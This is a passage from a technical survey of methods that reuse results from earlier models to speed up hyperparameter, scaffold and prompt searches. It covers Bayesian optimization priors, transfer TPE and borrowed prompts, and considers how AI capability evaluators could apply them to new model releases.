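where T is the number of tests on the new task and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. For 20 tests and a 10% chance of failure, that comes to at least 40 past tasks. The proof also assumes that every past task has a score for every configuration and that there are at least as many past tasks as configurations. With the 480 configurations from the earlier example, this would take 480 old models and 230,400 runs, or more than 400 years at ten runs a week. HyperBO works with far less in practice, because its kernel lets a result for one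 configuration inform the predictions for similar ones, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

A related theorem quantifies the error in the learned prior when past tasks are scarce. With N past tasks, the surrogate's variance at test number t is on average only (N − t)/N of the correct value. If N is ten, the variance is half the correct value by the fifth test. The search therefore becomes overconfident as it collects data and may stop exploring too early. Multiplying the variance by N/(N − t) corrects the average error.

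### A shared feature map that adapts to the new task

Wistuba and Grabocka (2021), in *Few-Shot Bayesian Optimization with Deep Kernel Surrogates*, let the new task change what the search learned from the old ones. Their method is called FSBO. A neural network φ turns each configuration into a list of numbers, and an ordinary kernel then compares the lists:

k_deep(c, c′) = k(φ(c), φ(c′))

The network can learn, for example, that two configurations with different settings tend to score alike. Each training step takes a small batch of results from one randomly chosen past task and adjusts the network and kernel to make those results more probable. The method also randomly scales and shifts the scores so that the network learns to handle tasks with different averages and ranges. On the new task, it briefly continues training the network on the few results available, which is called fine-tuning.

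Two of the experiments tuned a support vector machine and a regression method called GLMNet on 30 datasets each. Each dataset served in turn as the new task, with the other 29 as past tasks, and Wistuba and Grabocka ran each experiment ten times. The table gives the average gap between the best setting found and the best possible one, as a percentage of the range from worst to best.

| Method | GLMNet, 33 tests | GLMNet, 100 tests | SVM, 33 tests | SVM, 100 tests |
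|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.85 | 0.29 | 2.01 | 0.83 |
| Cold start | 1.32 | 0.73 | 1.94 | 1.14 |
| Ordinary search from five learned starting points | 0.86 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| FSBO | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| MetaBO | 11.02 | 10.96 | 12.39 | 11.93 |

FSBO did better after 33 tests than the cold start did after 100. But the cold start was a weak baseline, because random search beat it in three of the four columns. An ordinary Gaussian process did much better when it began with five settings chosen from the old data, and Wistuba and Grabocka recommended this as a standard comparison for any new transfer method.

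They also looked into why fine-tuning helped. Without it, the learned prior was so strong that the search got stuck on settings the prior predicted would be good. Wang and colleagues reported that HyperBO was at least six times as fast as FSBO on HPO-B, but they seem to have run FSBO without fine-tuning, so the comparison probably understates how well FSBO can perform.

Learned search rules can do far worse than random search, as MetaBO did in the last row of the table. MetaBO keeps an ordinary surrogate and learns the acquisition function, using reinforcement learning on past tasks. Its developers confirmed that Wistuba and Grabocka had run the code correctly, and explained that longer searches make the learning problem harder. On a third tuning problem, a rule trained for searches of 15 tests ended up with better settings than one trained for searches of 50. This matters because an evaluator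 might well learn a rule from short searches on old models and then be able to run more tests on the next one.

A learned rule can also be as simple as a fixed list of settings to try. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) produced such a list. A language model trained using the list, with nothing else changed, did much better than one trained with the default settings. The list was learned from a thousand tasks, however.

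### Transformers that propose tests or predict scores

OptFormer, which Chen, Song and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces both the surrogate and the acquisition function with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. *PFNs4BO* (Müller, Feurer and colleagues, 2023) reports that OptFormer trains on records of entire searches by other optimizers, along with information such as the names of the settings and the score. Given the results so far, it predicts what comes next in the record, including the next configuration to test. The past searches can have different settings from one another, a case HyperBO does not handle. But OptFormer learns from the choices in the old searches as well as from their scores. If past evaluators always tried one favourite scaffold first, a transformer trained on their records would probably do the same.

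Müller and colleagues took a different approach with prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which don't use past searches at all:

1. Write a program that generates artificial tasks from a chosen prior.
2. Generate a task, hide one of its results, and train a transformer to predict the hidden result from the others. Repeat this many times.
3. Freeze the transformer. During a real search, give it the results so far as input, and it outputs a probability distribution for the score of any untested configuration.

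The training minimizes

E[−log q(y | c, D)]

Here y is the hidden score, c is its configuration, D is the set of visible results, and q is the probability the transformer gives to y. A transformer that minimizes this quantity approximates the correct Bayesian prediction under the chosen prior. It can therefore represent priors that are hard to write as a kernel.

Müller and colleagues tested PFNs on three collections of tuning problems, including PD1 and HPO-B, and reported strong performance on all three. Using a prior in which 30% of the settings had no effect on the score greatly improved results on the three largest search spaces in HPO-B. Agent configurations may well be similar, with many settings that hardly matter. Adding a rough hint about where the best settings were also helped significantly when the hint was accurate.

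The program is useful to an evaluator because it can include events that have never happened. It could generate families of models in which one release in ten reverses the ranking of two scaffolds, and the transformer would learn to account for such reversals, though someone still has to choose how often they occur. The released network also handles too few settings for some agents. *Fast and Accurate Bayesian Optimization with Pre-trained Transformers for Constrained Engineering Problems* (2024) gives its limit as 18 settings, while Sengupta and Wang's agent had about 40.

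Researchers have kept developing both kinds of transformer. *α-PFN* (2026) applies PFNs to entropy search, a family of acquisition functions that pick the test expected to reveal the most about the best configuration. *BOFormer* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a search rule for problems with several objectives, which would suit an evaluator who cares about both scores and token costs. *GRPOformer* (2025) also applies reinforcement learning to hyperparameter tuning.

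### How much a wrong prior can cost

All of these methods can produce a prior that doesn't fit the new task. With enough tests, the mismatch hardly matters, because the data eventually outweigh any prior that gave the truth some probability, but evaluators can rarely run that many. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a limit on how much harm such a prior can do in a short search.

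Their basic result is for Thompson sampling. At each step, this rule draws one possible set of scores from the surrogate and tests the configuration that does best in that draw. Compared with using the correct prior, a wrong prior changes the expected total score over the whole search by at most

2 × H² × ε × B

H is the number of tests, and B is the largest possible difference between the average scores of two configurations. The distance between the two priors, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

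The number of tests, H, appears squared for two reasons. At each test, the wrong prior adds at most 2ε to the chance of a different choice, so the chance that the search goes differently at some point is at most 2Hε. A search that goes differently can then lose up to B on each of its H tests.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the evaluator can run ten tests. If ε is 0.01, the theorem limits the total loss to 2 × 10² × 0.01 = 2 points out of a possible 10. If ε is 0.05, the limit is 10 points, which is the largest possible loss, so the bound is useless. With 100 tests, the bound becomes useless once ε reaches 0.005.

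Suppose one release in ten has a configuration that works in a way the learned prior treats as impossible. Then ε is at least 0.1, and the limit guarantees nothing for any search of five or more tests. So the theorem covers small errors in a prior, such as those from estimating it with limited data, but not the omission of a kind of model that does occur.

Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that the upper limit can't be much improved in general, by constructing pairs of priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2, a quarter of that limit. These are worst cases, and many wrong priors cause smaller losses. The result also concerns the total score over all tests, while a capability evaluation needs only the best score, so a search can waste most of its budget and still succeed if it finds the best configuration at the end.

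The proof also needs an acquisition function whose choices change only slightly when the surrogate's probabilities change slightly. The upper confidence bound doesn't qualify, because a tiny change can alter which configuration has the highest bound. A version of the knowledge gradient that uses random sampling meets the requirement, but it multiplies the limit by a factor that grows with the number of configurations. For 480 configurations and ten samples at each of its two stages, the factor is 110,400.

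In one simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues measured how much experience it takes to learn a good prior. The simulation had only six configurations, in two groups of three with correlated scores, and allowed ten tests per task. A search that learned both the averages and the correlations soon beat one with a wrong prior, and after 5,000 practice tasks it was competitive with a search that had the correct prior from the start. The performance of a search that learned only the averages levelled off much lower. HyperBO got useful results from about 20 tasks, but it had much more data from each task and a kernel that related similar settings.

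### Whether model releases form one family

New model releases fit these methods' same-family condition badly, even though Bai and colleagues give a model update as a typical reason to run an optimization again.

Few earlier searches are available to learn from. A developer with a major release every three months would need ten years to accumulate 40 past tasks, the number in the HyperBO example. Including other developers' models would help, but only if those models respond to prompts and scaffolds in much the same way.

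Releases also come in order and tend to improve. A prior that treats tasks as independent draws from one family does not depend on their order, so shuffling the four models in the first table would not change it. Under configuration A, that prior has a mean of 35% for the fifth model's score, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Extrapolating the sequence 20, 30, 40, 50 gives 60%, which is more than two standard deviations higher.

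A general rise in scores does little harm by itself, because it doesn't change the ranking. One result of 60% under A was enough to correct the prediction for B. Configuration C is a greater worry because its scores stayed between 25% and 35% on all four models. The prior therefore gives it a standard deviation of only 5 points, and its upper confidence bound with κ = 2 is 40%. If the fifth model is the first that can use C properly, the search could miss this, because it favors B, which has a predicted score of 66%.

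An evaluator could learn from the changes in score between successive releases instead of the scores. A has gained 10 points each time, so the prior would predict another 10-point gain. This handles a steady trend, but it leaves one fewer data point when there are already few. Like guessing ρ from past releases, it also fails when a developer changes its training method. A prior learned only from models without post-training would not have included a jump like the one post-training gave GPT-4 in METR's study.

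Results from old models can also mislead if the models were too weak for the test. A model that fails every task scores zero under all configurations, so its results are flat. HPO-B contains a similar case. In two of its 16 search spaces, a few past tasks were completely flat (2 of 54 and 4 of 56), while none of the new tasks were. In those two spaces, priors that fitted the past tasks better tended to give worse searches. Wang and colleagues suspected that the flat tasks were the cause, although HyperBO still performed competitively. Evaluators should probably drop models that fail every task from the records before training a prior.

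### What to count as a task

If an evaluator uses a single benchmark, each release is one task, so eight releases give eight tasks. The prior describes how configurations behave on that benchmark. The evaluator has to assume that the releases are independent draws from one family, and eight releases are too few to check that assumption properly.

Counting every pair of release and benchmark as a task gives much larger numbers. Eight releases and 12 benchmarks make 96 tasks, comfortably more than the 40 in the example. But this assumes that a hacking benchmark and a biology benchmark reward similar configurations. It also treats the 12 results for one release as independent, when they share the same model and the same weaknesses. For estimating an average, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent tasks as

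N / (1 + (b − 1)r)

where b is the number of benchmarks per release and r is the correlation between two results from the same release. If r is 0.5, the 96 pairs are worth about 15 independent tasks. Adding more benchmarks could never raise that above 16, because there are still only eight releases. Pairs can teach the search a good deal about how benchmarks differ, but little about how the next model will differ from the last.

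The choice also affects how an evaluator should check a learned prior. If the training data include pairs from the same release as the test pair, the prior has already been fitted to results from that model, and the test will overstate how well it works on a new one. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem on PD1 by removing all tasks that shared a dataset with the test task. An evaluator should remove all pairs from the release under test and every later one, train on the rest, and compare the resulting search with a cold start. Eight releases allow at most seven such comparisons, and the earliest would have only one or two models in the training data.

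## Reusing good starting points and narrowed search spaces when the options change

The methods described so far mostly assume that the old and new models have the same options to search over, but new releases add tools, drop settings and accept longer inputs. An evaluator can still reuse old starting points or narrow the search space. Both take much less data than learning a prior, and a single old search can be enough. Nearly all the evidence again comes from tuning machine-learning algorithms.

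### Testing the old best configuration first

The simplest warm start first tests the configuration that did best on the source model, then continues as a cold start would. If that configuration does badly, the evaluator has lost one test. Because the search keeps the best result it finds, then apart from noise, its final score can't be lower than the old configuration's score on the new model.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which AI agents built forecasting programs. One agent adapted its program from a related task to the new data. Another started from scratch and cut its error from 0.6249 to 0.5962, but never did as well as the first agent's initial working attempt. This is a single example, and the two tasks were closely related.

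However, a good starting point doesn't guide the rest of the search. In *πBO*, Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022) started an ordinary Bayesian optimization from the configuration they expected to be best. Even when that expectation was sound, the search often improved little on its starting points.

### Weighting the search toward regions believed to be good

Their own method, πBO, keeps using the expectation throughout the search. The user supplies a probability π(c) that configuration c is the best one, and πBO multiplies the acquisition function by it:

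weighted value of c at test n = α(c) × π(c)^(β/n)

Here α is usually expected improvement, the average amount by which c would beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Expected improvement is never negative, so a larger weight always makes a configuration more attractive. The user picks β to express confidence in π. As n grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and every weight approaches 1.

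Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the total budget, so β = 2 for a search of 20 tests. Suppose old results suggest that one scaffold is nine times as likely as another to be in the best configuration. The preferred scaffold then has an advantage of 81 times at the first test, 9 times at the second, 3 times at the fourth and about 1.2 times at the twentieth.

Because the weight fades on this schedule whatever the results are, it is safer than a high correlation in a joint Gaussian process, where one bad old score could keep a configuration from ever being tested. An evaluator can get this protection by using old scores only in π, not in the surrogate. The probability must be above zero for every configuration, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

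Hvarfner and colleagues also proved that πBO's worst-case loss is at most

(largest π / smallest π)^(β/n)

times that of an ordinary search with expected improvement. In the example, the factor is about 1.2 at the last test, but 2.4 at the fifth. If the prior favoured one configuration over another by 1,000 to 1, it would be 2 at the last test and nearly 16 at the fifth. A very confident prior can therefore still do damage in a short search.

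On three standard tuning problems, πBO did much better than the ordinary search when the prior was informative. With a narrow prior placed on the worst region, it recovered to about the same result as the ordinary search within 100 tests. Another experiment tuned an image classifier, with the prior centred on the software's default settings, which came from earlier tuning. πBO did better after 4 tests than a cold start did after 50. On a second image task, it was 2.5 times as fast. An evaluator who inherits a well-tuned scaffold is in a similar position, provided the new model works well with the same settings.

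*Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Fehring, Wever and colleagues, 2025) describes DynaBO, a method that lets the user add further priors during the search. Each prior's influence starts to fade as soon as it is added. This would suit a team that reads through some failures and then suspects a particular tool is worth trying. DynaBO can also reject a prior. It draws some configurations from the prior and others from around the best result so far, then uses the surrogate to compare how promising the two groups look. If the prior's group looks worse by more than a set margin, DynaBO ignores the prior.

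The check helped against deliberately misleading priors on every problem but one, where it often failed to detect them. On two other problems it was overly strict and rejected good priors early on. It relies on the surrogate's predictions, so it is unlikely to help much when an evaluator has only three results from a new model.

### Cutting the search space to regions that worked before

An evaluator can also remove regions from the search instead of making them less likely. In *Learning search spaces for Bayesian optimization*, Perrone, Shen and colleagues (2019) take the best configuration from each old search and draw the smallest box that contains all of these configurations. Each numerical setting is then limited to the range between its smallest and largest values among them. They also tried an ellipsoid, which can fit more tightly because it leaves out the corners of the box.

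The method needs little data. When Perrone and colleagues tuned three kinds of classifier on 30 datasets each, three earlier problems were enough to help, and nine gave most of the gain. Eight random results from each problem made a sizable difference. Within the narrowed search space, even random search did about as well as Bayesian optimization. *Transfer Learning based Search Space Design for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022) presents another way to build promising search spaces automatically from past tasks.

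One unusual problem can make the box much larger, so Perrone and colleagues added a rule for dropping outliers. By default, the rule for boxes treats about half of the old best values as outliers. In one case, the best learning rate was about 1 on one dataset and at most 0.3 on all the others. Leaving out such values improved the results.

The outlier may be the most informative value for an evaluator. Suppose one setting controls how many tokens of an agent's history the scaffold passes to the model, and the best values on four successive models were 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 100,000. The box runs from 20,000 to 100,000, but the outlier rule might discard the newest model's result and lower the upper limit to 40,000. If the next model can use a million tokens, both boxes exclude the values that take advantage of this, because a box never extends beyond the old best values.

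The method doesn't narrow categorical settings, so it would never remove a prompt or a tool set. Most of Sengupta and Wang's 40 settings were on/off switches, which the box would not narrow. An evaluator who drops the scaffolds that did badly on old models is using their own cruder rule, which can remove such options.

Perrone and colleagues checked whether narrowing the search space had excluded good configurations by searching the full space with 16 times as many tests. They concluded that this was not a concern in practice. However, each experiment kept the same algorithm and changed only the dataset. Hvarfner and colleagues warn that narrowing the space can miss important regions and lead to poor results.

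The possible loss has two parts. If R is the reduced set of configurations, then

best in C − best found = (best in C − best in R) + (best in R − best found)

More testing shrinks only the second part of the loss. Fauvel, Pavone and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space*. They develop methods for personalizing drug doses, and use a simulator to narrow the options before testing anything on the real system, much as an evaluator might use an old model. They measured the trade-off on an artificial problem where they could set the first part of the loss. The table shows how far each search was from the best possible score after 60 tests, in thousandths, so lower is better. The restricted search always covered two dimensions, and the full-space figures are the best of three methods.

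| Loss built into the restriction | Restricted search | Full space, 6 settings | Full space, 8 settings | Full space, 16 settings | Full space, 32 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 21.6 | 149.1 | 489.7 |
| 62.5 | 68.8 | 8.3 | 19.0 | 108.3 | 534.0 |
| 250 | 256.3 | 7.3 | 22.2 | 140.1 | 637.2 |

With 32 settings, pruning helped even when it excluded much better configurations, because the full search couldn't find them in 60 tests. With six or eight settings, it helped only when it excluded nothing better. So pruning can be reasonable for a short search over a large space. But an evaluator doesn't know how much pruning lowers the best achievable result for a new model, and can't estimate this from tests inside the reduced space.

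### Searching again after the system has changed

Most earlier work on transfer kept the algorithm and changed the data. Stoll, Franke and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Across Developer Adjustments*, studied a problem much closer to a new model release, in which a developer tunes an algorithm, changes the algorithm itself, and has to tune it again.

They distinguish changes that leave the search space unchanged from changes that alter it. A developer might rewrite the code or switch hardware while keeping every option. Similarly, a model update might leave the prompts and tools unchanged. Other changes add or remove a whole setting or some of the values within an existing one.

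Their search method is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE). A Gaussian process predicts the score of each configuration, whereas TPE asks what good configurations have in common. It works as follows:

1. Sort the tested configurations into a good group and a bad group.
2. Estimate how common each kind of configuration is in each group, giving some probability to values near those already tested.
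3. Test the configuration with the highest ratio of its frequency in the good group to its frequency in the bad group.

Suppose an evaluator has tested 20 configurations and puts the best six in the good group. Five of those six used a web browser, compared with four of the other 14. Ignoring the smoothing, the ratio is (5/6)/(4/14) ≈ 2.9 with the browser and (1/6)/(10/14) ≈ 0.23 without it, so TPE favours the browser. TPE is convenient for agent configurations because it needs no measure of distance between prompts or tool sets.

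Stoll and colleagues compared four ways of reusing the old search:

- Best first. Test the best old configuration, with values sampled for any new settings, then run an ordinary TPE search.
- Transfer TPE. Draw shared settings from a TPE model of the old results and new settings at random. Switch to a model of the new results once there are enough of them.
- Only optimize new. Keep the best old values for all shared settings and tune only the new ones.
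- Drop unimportant. Estimate how much each old setting affected the scores, and tune only the new settings and the old ones of above-average importance.

Transfer TPE makes the switch after 2(d + 1) tests, where d is the number of settings. An evaluator choosing a prompt, a scaffold, a tool set and a token budget has four settings, so the old results would guide the first ten tests. For an agent with 40 settings, they would guide the first 82, which would take Sengupta and Wang at least eight weeks. Even during those tests, the underlying software picks some configurations at random, for example a third of them.

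The study used eight benchmarks, each with three to ten tasks. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for an evaluator. This analogy is not part of the study.

| Algorithm | What the developer changed | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Layers 16 times as wide, twice the training, batch size fixed | Larger model, with one option gone |
| Neural network | New choice of activation function per layer, new learning-rate schedule | Updated model with extra switches |
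| Network architecture search | One more operation to choose from at each position | New tool for existing agents |
| Network architecture search | One more node, adding three settings | Another agent in the scaffold |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | Four fixed settings become adjustable | Developer exposes hidden controls |
| XGBoost | Four hidden settings change | Model update with the same options |
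| Support vector machine | New similarity function, one setting replaced by another | New scaffold with its own setting |
| Support vector machine | Wider range for one setting | Longer context window |

For each benchmark, Stoll and colleagues measured the average score that a cold-start TPE search reached after 10, 20 and 40 tests, then counted how many tests each warm start needed to reach the same score. They did this with old searches of 10, 20 and 40 tests, repeated everything with 100 random seeds, and stopped each run at 400 tests.

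### How much the old search saved

Testing the old best first was 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as the cold start on average, and transfer TPE was 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast. Combining the two was usually a little faster than using either alone.

| Tests in the old search | Target: cold start's score after | Best first | Transfer TPE | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 tests | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 20 tests | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
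| 10 | 40 tests | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 10 tests | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 20 tests | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 40 tests | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 10 tests | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 20 tests | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 40 tests | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The speedup shrank as the target score rose. After an old search of 40 tests, best first was 2.6 times as fast at reaching the easiest target but only 1.6 times as fast at reaching the hardest. This makes sense because one good inherited configuration can meet an easy target immediately, while a hard target usually takes further searching.

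The number of tests saved still went up. A speedup of 2.6 cuts 10 tests to about 4, saving 6, while a speedup of 1.6 cuts 40 tests to 25, saving 15. So an evaluator with a fixed goal saves more tests by reusing old results when the goal is ambitious, though a smaller share of the total.

A search for the most a model can do has no fixed target, and the hardest target in the study was only the average result of a cold start after 40 tests. The figures don't show whether a warm start would eventually find a better configuration. If the speedup kept falling as targets got harder, it would approach 1, meaning a warm start would be no faster than a cold one.

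The speedup also grew with the number of tests in the old search. At the easiest target, the speedup from best first rose from 1.6 with 10 old tests to 2.6 with 40. Stoll and colleagues suggest that developers could use the savings to run shorter searches after each change. An evaluator who did that at every release would have fewer results to reuse at the next one, and the benefit might gradually disappear. The study covers only one change at a time, so it doesn't test this.

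The other two strategies, tuning only the new settings and dropping those that had seemed unimportant, often failed to reach the target even with ten times as many tests as the cold start. They failed so often that Stoll and colleagues couldn't calculate a meaningful speedup. Cold-start TPE, transfer TPE and best first failed in only 0–6% of cases.

Both failing strategies restrict the search, and no amount of testing can find what they exclude. Perrone and colleagues' boxes were much less harmful, probably because they let every setting vary somewhat and the algorithm hadn't changed. Freezing a setting is riskier because one that mattered little for old models may matter a lot for a new one. An evaluator who keeps last year's scaffold and tries only the new tool is taking this risk.

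None of these benchmarks involved a language model. Abraham, Nguyen and Devatine (2026), in *Bandits in Prod*, used TPE to tune a question-answering system, choosing the language model, the prompt template, the number of Wikipedia passages and the temperature. Their version of TPE did worse than methods that changed one setting at a time, including one that altered the best configuration found so far. The settings hardly interacted, which favours small changes, and TPE spent more tests on configurations far from the best one. TPE could do better than those methods on an agent whose tools only help with the right scaffold, because those settings do interact.

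*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives more direct evidence on language models, though it concerns settings for training a model on human preferences. Good settings did not transfer reliably across model sizes and families. Even when two models ranked the settings similarly, using one model's best setting on the other could hurt performance. Training the target model for about 30% of a full run could be a better guide than results from a model of a neighbouring size. An evaluator could similarly try several configurations from earlier searches on a small share of the tasks before choosing one for a full test.

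### When a release adds a tool or a longer context

A search guided by old results has no reason to try a value that didn't exist before. Stoll and colleagues deal with this in transfer TPE by setting aside a fixed share of the tests. They first draw a value from the old model, then replace it with a random new value with probability

p = size of the added part / size of the whole new range

The size of a list of options is the number of options in it. Suppose an evaluator had five tool sets and the release adds a sixth. Each of the first ten tests then has a one-in-six chance of using the new set, and the chance that none of the ten uses it is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%.

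For numerical settings, the share depends on the scale. Suppose the scaffold could pass the old model between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of history, and the new model accepts up to a million. On an ordinary scale, 900,000 of the 990,000 tokens in the new range are above the old limit, so 91% of the guided tests would use more history than the old limit. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally, the share is 50%. Stoll and colleagues use the logarithmic scale when the search samples the setting that way.

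How an evaluator defines a new tool also affects when and how often the search tests it. If the tool is added as a sixth tool set, it gets a sixth of the tests. If it is added as a separate on/off switch, half the tests use it, because transfer TPE samples new settings at random. Best first can include the tool in its first test if the tool has its own switch, but not if it belongs to a new value of an old setting, because the search copies the old best value.

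The rule guarantees some tests of the new option, but most of them combine it with choices that suited the old model. Suppose the new tool set is useful only with one of four scaffolds, and that scaffold did badly before, so sampling based on the old results picks it only 5% of the time. If a third of the tests are fully random, the chance that the first ten all miss the right combination is about 82%, compared with 65% for purely random sampling. An evaluator who suspects that a new tool needs a different scaffold should deliberately test some pairings of the two.

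### Using old results that lack the new setting

Later work adapts Gaussian processes to search spaces that change. In *Sample-Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Transfer Learning for Heterogeneous Search Spaces*, Deshwal, Cakmak and colleagues (2024) tested two methods on one artificial problem and two tuning problems, usually with 30 results per earlier search. Both methods did better than a cold start on the tuning problems.

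One method fills in the missing setting, either with a fixed value or with one it estimates from the data. For a tool that didn't exist, the evaluator knows the right value is "off". Filling it in can make a large difference to a configuration that failed before. In the earlier example, a configuration scored −1.5 on an old model, and the correlation between the models was 0.9. Its upper confidence bound was 0.11, too low for the search to try it. If switching the new tool on lowers the correlation between two otherwise identical configurations to 0.5, the old score's correlation with the new model's score is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 when the tool is on. The configuration's bound then rises to 1.29 with the tool on and stays at 0.11 with it off.

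The other method compares old and new configurations only on the settings they share. It doesn't require the missing values, and it did best on one problem with only ten results from each old search. But the old failure counts equally against the configuration with the new tool and the one without it. Filling in "off" seems better when the evaluator knows that the tool was absent. Stoll and colleagues point out that a search algorithm can't distinguish a new component from an old setting that was fixed and hidden, so somebody has to supply that information.

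*Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization on Heterogeneous Search Spaces* (2023) goes further and pre-trains a model that can transfer to a search space it has never seen. Deshwal and colleagues doubt that this suits cases with little data, because it relies on a neural network and hand-written descriptions of each setting. Data on successive versions of the same system exists for other kinds of software. *Linux Kernel Configurations at Scale* (2025) provides more than 243,000 configurations from seven versions of the Linux kernel, whose thousands of options change from release to release. However, the dataset records the size of the compiled kernel, which is much easier to predict than an agent's success rate.

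Old results can also make a search explore too little. Abraham and colleagues' method tries new configurations less and less often, keeping the total tried close to the square root of the number of requests served. After 10,000 requests it has tried about 100 configurations, and it would try only one more in the next 100 requests. If a new option arrives at that point, the method restarts the schedule but keeps all the old scores, and it tries ten new configurations in those 100 requests. In their setting, a new language model is one more option in a system that can still use the old ones, so the old scores remain valid. When the new model is the one being tested, an evaluator can restart the schedule in the same way, but the old scores describe a different model and should count for less.

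## Reusing prompts that were tuned for an earlier model

A prompt is the easiest part of a configuration to reuse, because an evaluator only has to paste it in. Researchers have also tested prompt reuse directly on language models, which they have rarely done for the search methods described so far. Their tests covered reasoning questions, chess puzzles and object detection, but not agent tasks or dangerous capabilities.

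### How a program tunes a prompt

Evaluators can improve a prompt by hand or leave the work to a program. Automatic prompt optimization usually goes like this:

1. Run a simple prompt on a batch of practice questions with known answers.
2. Show a language model the prompt and some of the wrong answers, and ask what went wrong.
3. Ask it to rewrite the prompt to fix those mistakes.
4. Score the new prompt on separate validation questions, and keep it if it does better.
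5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then measure the best prompt on test questions that the search never used.

There are many kinds of prompt optimizer. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared six in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. Two of them leave the instructions unchanged and add worked examples, chosen from practice questions the model has already answered correctly. Another, MIPROv2, writes several candidate instructions, collects examples, and uses Bayesian optimization to find a good combination of the two.

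Tuning a prompt can take thousands of model calls. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*, Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) needed about 3,000 to 9,600 calls per task to tune a prompt for GPT-4o with a standard optimizer. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to reuse a prompt tuned last year. But tuning rewrote that prompt in response to the earlier model's mistakes, and the next model may make different ones.

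An evaluator can test an old prompt on a new model in three ways:

- Compare it with a plain prompt. If the old prompt does better, it is at least worth including among the candidates.
- Compare it with a prompt tuned for the new model. The difference is how much the evaluator underestimates the model by not searching again.
- Use it as the starting point for new tuning, and compare the result with tuning that starts from a plain prompt. With equal budgets this compares a warm start with a cold start, so a worse result is negative transfer.

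### Old prompts against plain prompts

Lesort and colleagues tuned prompts for eight models on 559 chess puzzles and tested the prompts on another 559. They then ran the best prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, on each of the other models. The reused prompt scored higher than a plain one-sentence prompt in 31 of the 49 pairs, lower in 16 and the same in two.

Seven of those 31 gains came from one prompt, tuned for Jev 1.13, which raised the scores of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Without it, the count is 24 gains and 16 losses, which is close to what chance could produce. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own tuned prompt, but that prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. So an evaluator can't assume that the prompt that helped the old model most will also help the new one. The researchers also picked each prompt by its score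 on the same test puzzles they used to measure transfer, which may have made the prompts look better than they are.

In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an optimizer called GRACE to tune prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks. The tuned prompts raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy by 16.7 points. Without further tuning, they raised Llama-3.3-70B's average accuracy by 7.2 points and GPT-4.1's by 5.9 points. But on one task, epistemic reasoning, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 87% to 82.5%.

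Both studies mostly moved prompts between unrelated models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes a move from Qwen3-VL-8B to a newer version, Qwen3.5-9B, but the prompts consisted of one to three learned tokens rather than text. These tokens are lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were words. The researchers trained them on 20 object-detection data sets, with ten labelled images each, and loaded them into the newer model unchanged.

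On the newer model, the prompts raised the average detection score, on a scale from 0 to 100, only from 9.9 to 10.7. This was about a fifth of the gain on the older model, where the same prompts had raised the average from 10.8 to 14.7. Scores on the newer model rose on 13 data sets by an average of 2.9 points and fell on the other seven by an average of 3.1, so an evaluator with only one of these data sets would probably have seen a much larger effect than the average, in either direction. Some of the changes are noise, because each result came from a single run and scores varied by 20–28% between random seeds.

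### Old prompts against freshly tuned ones

A borrowed prompt that beats a plain one can give an evaluator false confidence. Shi and colleagues also ran their optimizer directly on GPT-4.1, which shows how much accuracy the borrowed prompts missed. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Plain prompt | Prompt tuned for DeepSeek-V3 | Prompt tuned for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 43.0 | 52.0 | 94.5 |
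| Translation errors | 72.9 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Sarcasm | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Movie recommendation | 75.0 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 87.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
| Average | 74.3 | 80.2 | 93.8 |

On average, the borrowed prompts produced about 30% of the gain from fresh tuning. The geometry task, which asks the model to name a shape from the code that draws it, accounts for most of the shortfall. An evaluator who used only the borrowed prompt would have concluded that GPT-4.1 could name about half the shapes, when it could name nearly all of them. If the task had tested a dangerous capability, this would have been a serious underestimate.

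Retuning a prompt for the new model doesn't always improve the score, though. In the chess study, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles with the prompt borrowed from Jev 1.13, and an average of 16.3% with the best optimizer that Lesort and colleagues ran on it. Four of the eight models showed no significant gain from any optimizer. One method of adding worked examples lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%, although the method had chosen the examples for that model. The final comparison should therefore include a plain prompt too.

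### Old prompts as a starting point for new tuning

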